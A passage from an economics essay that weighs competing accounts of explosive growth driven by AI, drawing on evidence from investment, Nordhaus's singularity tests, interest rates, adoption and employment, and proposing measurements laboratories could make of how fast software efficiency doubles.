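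output = z^(1−α) · K^α

Here K is the sector's capital, α is the capital share and z is the sector's productivity. A company that maximises its value keeps buying chips until the last one earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. In this equation, what the last chip earns depends only on the ratio of z to K, so if z rises 2.7-fold, the company wants 2.7 times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter use the capital that companies are buying to infer the productivity they must be expecting. Productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment projected up to 2027.

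Such a jump would add about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. In the model, there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If these further jumps happen, the gain could reach 58 points. Even 5 points is far above Acemoglu's forecast.

The argument makes good use of the fact that people are risking their own companies' money. But their spending only shows what they believe, and each company may also have reasons to invest that don't benefit the industry as a whole. Two cloud companies might each build data centres mainly to keep customers from moving to the other, and both end up with spare capacity. The model also assumes that global investors will supply any amount of capital at a fixed rate of return, an assumption investors called into question in November.

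The more important limitation for the accelerationist claim is the direction of causation. In this model, productivity jumps by chance and capital follows. Investment doesn't make the next jump more likely, so even the model's most dramatic scenario isn't evidence that accumulation feeds back into invention.

### The railways of the 1840s

The same method, applied to Britain in 1847, would have shown enormous expected gains from railways. Investment in them reached around 7% of national income, compared with the 2.4% of American output that Wachter and Wachter calculate for AI in 2026. Much of the traffic was slow to arrive, and rival companies built competing lines. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Investors had overestimated how much of the gain they would keep, though they were broadly right about what railways could do. By then the network had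 roughly tripled in length, to about 6,000 miles, and it carried passengers and coal for generations.

An AI crash would leave less behind than a crash in railway investment. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully. Companies usually write such equipment off within about six years, whereas a railway cutting lasts for centuries. The buildings and power connections would survive, and so would the algorithms, which cost nothing to keep.

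### How much growth the loop can pay for

AI's earnings can support growth, but much more slowly than now. Amazon's cloud business makes a profit after depreciation, so it could replace worn-out equipment and still expand. If outside funding stopped, the five large builders could raise their spending only about as fast as their operating cash flow, which has been growing at 23% a year. Spending would then double every 3.3 years instead of every 16 months, and income from advertising, shopping and older software would still pay for part of it.

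Depreciation will also soon rise steeply, because most of the equipment is new. If the $220 billion that Amazon expects to invest in 2026 lasts six years on average, it will add about $37 billion a year to the company's costs, half of what its cloud business now earns in a year. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both companies are counting on revenue that customers have not yet fully committed to paying, and until it arrives, other people's savings fund part of the investment.

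## Which observations would tell the accounts apart?

All the accounts of growth can explain the data-centre boom, so it can't show which one is right. Investors would buy chips if capital accumulation reinforced itself, if more researchers sped up growth, if a new growth mode were starting, or if software were about to improve itself.

### What each account predicts

The accounts disagree mainly about y, the quantity whose size sets the growth rate. In Land's account, y is capital. Higher profits pay for more investment, and the larger capital stock should then grow at a higher percentage rate, whatever the machines can do. This acceleration should start with industrial capitalism, since few earlier owners had rivals who forced them to reinvest.

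In Kremer's account, y is the number of people who can have ideas and share them. Growth should therefore accelerate under any economic system, including a peasant empire, and should stop accelerating once extra output no longer produces more inventors. Erdil and Besiroglu use models of this kind to predict that, until machines can do research, no leading economy will sustain growth much above about 3% a year, which is roughly the fastest rate at which populations grow.

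Hanson's growth modes have no such y. Each sector grows at its own constant rate, and the total speeds up when a faster sector overtakes the rest, which can happen with little warning. Suppose a new sector doubles every month and starts at 0.1% of the size of the old economy. After five months it is still only about 3% as large, but after ten it has caught up.

In an intelligence explosion, y is the efficiency of AI software. The acceleration should appear on a fixed set of chips, in the few laboratories that have enough chips, before output changes.

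| Observation | Capital feedback | Hyperbolic growth | Growth modes | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth before 1700 | No acceleration | Gradual acceleration | Steady, apart from the jump to farming | No prediction |
| Profits and investment rise, research effort doesn't | Growth accelerates | No lasting acceleration | No acceleration | No acceleration |
| States pay for far more research, profits stay flat | No acceleration | Growth accelerates | No acceleration | Only if AI does the research |
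| Doubling time of the fastest sector | Shrinks as its capital grows | Shrinks as research effort grows | Constant | Shrinks on fixed chips |
| Warning in national statistics | Decades | Decades | Months or a few years | Little, because laboratories change first |
| A boom in AI investment | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Much faster growth once machines do all work | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

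The last two rows can't separate the accounts. Full automation also makes them hard to separate by other means, because once machines do all the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of machines, and capital feedback and hyperbolic growth predict much the same path. The model by Davidson and colleagues already combines a loop through research with a loop through investment. The best time to tell the accounts apart is therefore before full automation or during the transition to it.

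### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for trends in American data that should change as an economy approaches runaway growth. A draft of the article, Nordhaus (2017), explains the mechanism.

Cheaper computing doesn't transform an economy on its own, because people also need food, energy and materials. A lot depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and all other inputs. If it is below one, the other inputs become the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference. If it is above one, firms keep shifting towards information capital until it does nearly all the work. Growth then approaches

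growth rate = h + s·Y/K

where h is the rate at which information capital improves, s is the saving rate, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K itself grows at the rate h, so the growth rate keeps rising.

Nordhaus simulated this with a fixed labour force, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth became extremely fast. He counts growth of 20% a year as a singularity, and the simulated economy reaches it at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

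The table compares his main tests with more recent figures, mostly from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The row on capital prices comes from the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, which summarizes the published version.

| What should happen | Nordhaus's result | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | About 1, so ambiguous | No more than 1, according to Trammell and Korinek |
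| Productivity growth rises | Fell after the 1950s, to 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | 0.8% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year since 2000 | About 38% in 2025 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Slowly falling ratio | Capital up 2.7%, output up 2.6% in 2025 |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away | Software, research and similar assets supplied about 60% of capital growth in 2024 |
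| Capital gets rapidly cheaper | Slow fall outside computing | AI answers far cheaper, memory chips dearer |

The 38% figure is the weight on capital that makes the Bureau's growth rates for 2025 add up. Because the published rates are rounded, the true weight could be anywhere between 31% and 44%, so the figure can't show whether capital's share has continued to rise. Productivity growth is a more direct test and still shows no acceleration, though a single year is too noisy to prove much.

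Nordhaus also checked whether measurement errors could be hiding a boom. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, productivity should appear to rise without explanation in the industries that use them. He found no broad rise of this kind up to 2014.

His results for consumers supported the same conclusion. He compared prices and spending for 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to have a slightly shrinking share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year. Information technology was an exception, since its share rose as its prices fell. But even a strong shift in spending towards fast-improving goods would only bring overall growth up to the rate of those goods, so a growth rate that rises without limit has to come from production.

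### How much warning would these tests give?

Nordhaus estimated that the capital share would not reach 80% until about 2100 by extending its recent rise of 0.47 points a year in a straight line. In his own model, however, the share rises faster over time. If his equations start from a share of 40%, with capital growing by 3% a year, the share rises by 0.6 points a year at first and reaches 80% after about 52 years, instead of the 85 that a straight line takes. The observed rise is therefore less reassuring than the 2100 date suggests. But the same calculation starts with output growing by 5% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the American economy doesn't seem to be on this path.

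The capital–output ratio is a fragile test because whether it rises or falls depends on how statisticians treat quality. In the simulation, the ratio rises if a computer that is twice as good counts as twice as much capital. It falls if statisticians count what the computer cost, because each dollar of capital produces more and more output. The American figures do adjust for quality, but if the adjustment were too small, a falling ratio could be a sign of what Nordhaus was looking for.

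Wages have a similar problem. In Nordhaus's simulation they grow by 200% a year by year 80, because workers remain slightly useful and have an enormous amount of capital to work with. In the published version, Nordhaus therefore counts slowing wage growth as evidence against a singularity. But Trammell and Korinek show that wages can also fall during runaway growth, so someone using Nordhaus's test could mistake a warning sign for reassurance.

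A more serious difficulty is that the elasticity may change suddenly. In Trammell and Korinek's model, firms start buying robots only once wages are high enough. Until then, capital's share stays constant, the ratio of capital to output looks normal, and all of Nordhaus's tests are negative, so they give no warning of the change. Afterwards, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, and the labour share starts to fall towards zero.

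One commenter in the forum discussion thought Nordhaus's evidence was too short-term to settle the matter but still had some weight. Because acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, the commenter expected the recent slow decades to delay any explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports a similar view from the researcher Tom Davidson in 2021. He thought that if explosive growth were close, some part of the economy should already be growing very fast. He took the absence of such a sector mainly as evidence against explosive growth before 2050, not against it altogether. AI chips are now a candidate, since the computing power of those sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

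Nordhaus's tests mostly concern capital feedback. He assumed that information capital improves at a constant rate, so his model has no loop in which software improves software, and negative results are weak evidence about whether such a loop could start. They are still evidence against the claim that capitalism is already running away, because a runaway that depends on no future breakthrough should already show up in the statistics he examined.

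### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices might give an earlier warning, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. They would rather borrow and spend some of their future income now. If enough people do this, interest rates have to rise until somebody is willing to lend. The simplest version of the argument is the formula

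r = ρ + θ·g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ measures impatience. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save, so that fear should raise interest rates too.

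The link between growth and interest rates also appears in real data, though it is weaker than in this example. Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with interest rates across many countries and found that when forecasters raised their long-run growth forecast by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, expected growth of 30% would still mean rates of around 17%. But changes in growth forecasts explained only a small part of the movement in rates.

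Real rates have risen recently but are nowhere near 17%. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. In August 2026 the 30-year version sold at a yield of 2.973%, the highest since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), which attributes most of that year's rise to an inflation shock. In the formula, a yield of 3% corresponds to growth of about 2% a year. Professional forecasters' expectations have also risen only modestly. Their median forecast for productivity growth over ten years went from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026).

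In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Investors may instead think an explosion is quite likely but far from certain. If growth stays at 1%, a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years is worth 55 cents today. If growth jumps to 30% after 20 years, the bond is worth only 3 cents today, because the people who receive the dollar will hardly need it. Investors who are unsure pay an average of these two *prices*, and most of that average comes from the case where growth stays at 1%.

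| Chance of 30% growth starting in 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A one-in-four chance of an explosion adds less than a percentage point to interest rates, and a one-in-four chance of extinction within 30 years adds about as much. Ordinary causes, such as government borrowing, can easily move rates by that amount. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't sure an explosion will happen, but poor evidence that they think it unlikely.

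### Objections to the interest-rate test

Higher growth doesn't always make an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss one such case, in which new goods keep extra money worth having. A billionaire in 1900 couldn't buy an antibiotic, and people who expect a cure for ageing in 2050 might save every cent for it. Chow and colleagues also accept that people who care only about being richer than their neighbours would have no reason to save less when everyone gets richer together. People also have a good reason to save if they're uncertain whether they'll become rich or unemployed.

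Other mechanisms would make the test stronger. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) considers a case in which a household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much AI labour it will control. Competition for wealth could then raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before the AI exists.

Nordhaus wrote in his draft that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. This is hard to reconcile with his equation, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output. In Trammell and Korinek's automated economy, the interest rate equals the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, since nobody would lend for less than they could earn by owning a machine.

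The evidence hardest to reconcile with the simple theory comes from bond markets. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that yields should rise if good news about AI raises growth expectations.

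Taken at face value, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss less gloomy explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would push rates down even if growth picked up. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would help the government repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield on a safer bond. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. They suggest that investors take AI seriously, but if good news can lower yields, the level of yields is a poor measure of how much growth investors expect.

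AI doesn't seem to be behind the recent rise in rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, estimate that the real rate investors expect in the long run has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the three days around each major piece of AI news, that rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

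Even a perfect interest-rate test would show only when investors expect fast growth, not which mechanism they think will produce it. The test would also fail if growth modes arrive with little warning, because yields would stay low until the new one had nearly begun.

### Adoption, jobs and profits in late 2026

Surveys of businesses and records of layoffs show how far AI has already changed ordinary work. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies report some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

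Fortune also reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of more than 165 million, and companies may sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI has also created work over the same years. Goldman estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that hiring has stalled.

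These figures are strong evidence that machines are not yet replacing workers across the economy, which counts against any version of capital feedback in which they already are. The figures also fit badly with the idea that ordinary firms are now using AI profits to buy more AI at an accelerating rate, but McKinsey's survey can't rule this out. It counts a company that gained 1% the same as one that gained 20%, so the gains could grow a great deal while the share of companies reporting an effect stayed at 37%.

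The figures are much weaker evidence for or against the other accounts. A new growth mode looks like a small sector until shortly before it takes over, so AI's small effect on employment fits both the early years of a new mode and a useful but ordinary technology. Hyperbolic growth depends on how much research gets done, not on how many businesses use AI. An intelligence explosion could begin before most businesses had ever used AI.

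### Why output would be the last to show it

An intelligence explosion would start in a very small part of the economy. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $108 billion of services a year, about a third of 1% of American output. If their sales doubled in a year and nothing else changed, national output would rise by only a third of 1%. A mild winter or a strike can change a quarter's figures by that much.

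A laboratory whose AI could improve its own software would have a reason to move chips from paying customers to research, so its revenue could fall at first while its software was improving faster than ever. Better software might also appear in the statistics mostly as lower prices. The AI answers a law firm buys count as an input, so they add to measured output only if the firm uses them to produce more or better legal work.

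Putting the software's abilities to use also takes time. After a model designs a better battery, someone still has to test the design, build a factory and sell the batteries. Annual productivity figures then appear only after the year has ended. In the earlier example with r at 1.4, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 1.6 years. By then, economists would have at most one complete year of productivity data.

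### What laboratories could measure

The most direct measurement is the doubling time of software efficiency on a fixed set of chips. A laboratory could choose a demanding set of tasks and record each month how much computing its best software needs to reach a given score. If r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes 100 days, the next two take 87 and 76 days. If r is 0.7, they take 123 and 152 days. Three doublings would be enough to tell these cases apart if the measurements were accurate to within about 10%.

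A weak acceleration would be much harder to detect. At Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for B, 0.05, the first three doublings take 100, 97 and 93 days, which looks like steady progress. The tenth still takes 73 days, and by the end of it software has improved a thousandfold. The laboratory would notice that progress was very fast long before it could show that it was accelerating.

The laboratory would also have to record how much research went into each doubling. Software can improve faster because AI is doing more of the research, or because the laboratory hired more people and bought more chips, and only the first is evidence of an intelligence explosion.

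An experiment could test for bottlenecks more directly than past spending data can. A company could give some research teams ten times as many AI agents as others but the same computing budget for experiments. If those teams made discoveries several times as fast, that would show that thinking can largely replace experiments. If they were hardly any faster, additional AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips, and the software loop would probably stall. The experiment would be expensive because the teams would need to work on similar problems for long enough to make real discoveries, but a company that plans to automate its research has a strong reason to run it.

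Another useful measurement is the share of the work that still needs people, including choosing what to study. The measured share can fall quickly just because researchers hand over the easiest tasks, so a better measure is how much progress slows when people stop directing the AI agents for a few weeks.

None of this helps the public unless companies publish the results, and they have commercial reasons not to. Outsiders can track the price of a given level of performance, but that price also reflects cheaper chips, competition and decisions about which models to sell. A sudden improvement at a company that had not bought more chips would be a better clue.

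### Findings that would count heavily against each account

The strongest evidence against capital feedback would be a long period in which capital kept growing but economic growth didn't speed up. The decades since 1960 are such a period. Defenders can reply that machines couldn't yet do research, but this adds a threshold in machine ability that the original claim didn't need. Even the revised claim would explain little of a future acceleration that continued while profits and investment fell.

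Better evidence about the distant past could also undermine the hyperbolic growth account. If archaeologists established that population grew at a constant rate from the start of farming until 1700, the account would lose the long acceleration it depends on, leaving only the jump to industry. Present estimates are too poor to rule this out.

Hanson's growth modes would be hard to defend if world growth climbed gradually from 3% a year to 30% over several decades without settling at any rate on the way. A slow start alone would not refute them, because his formula spreads the switch to industry over a long time. But a new mode must eventually have a constant doubling time, so a sector whose doubling time kept shrinking even after it made up most of the economy would not be a growth mode in his sense.

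An intelligence explosion through software alone would become very unlikely if AI did nearly all the research at a leading laboratory and each doubling of efficiency on the same chips still took longer than the one before. Several such doublings in a row, on different kinds of task, would show that r is below one under the theory's conditions. No laboratory has reached those conditions yet, because people still choose much of what AI agents work on.
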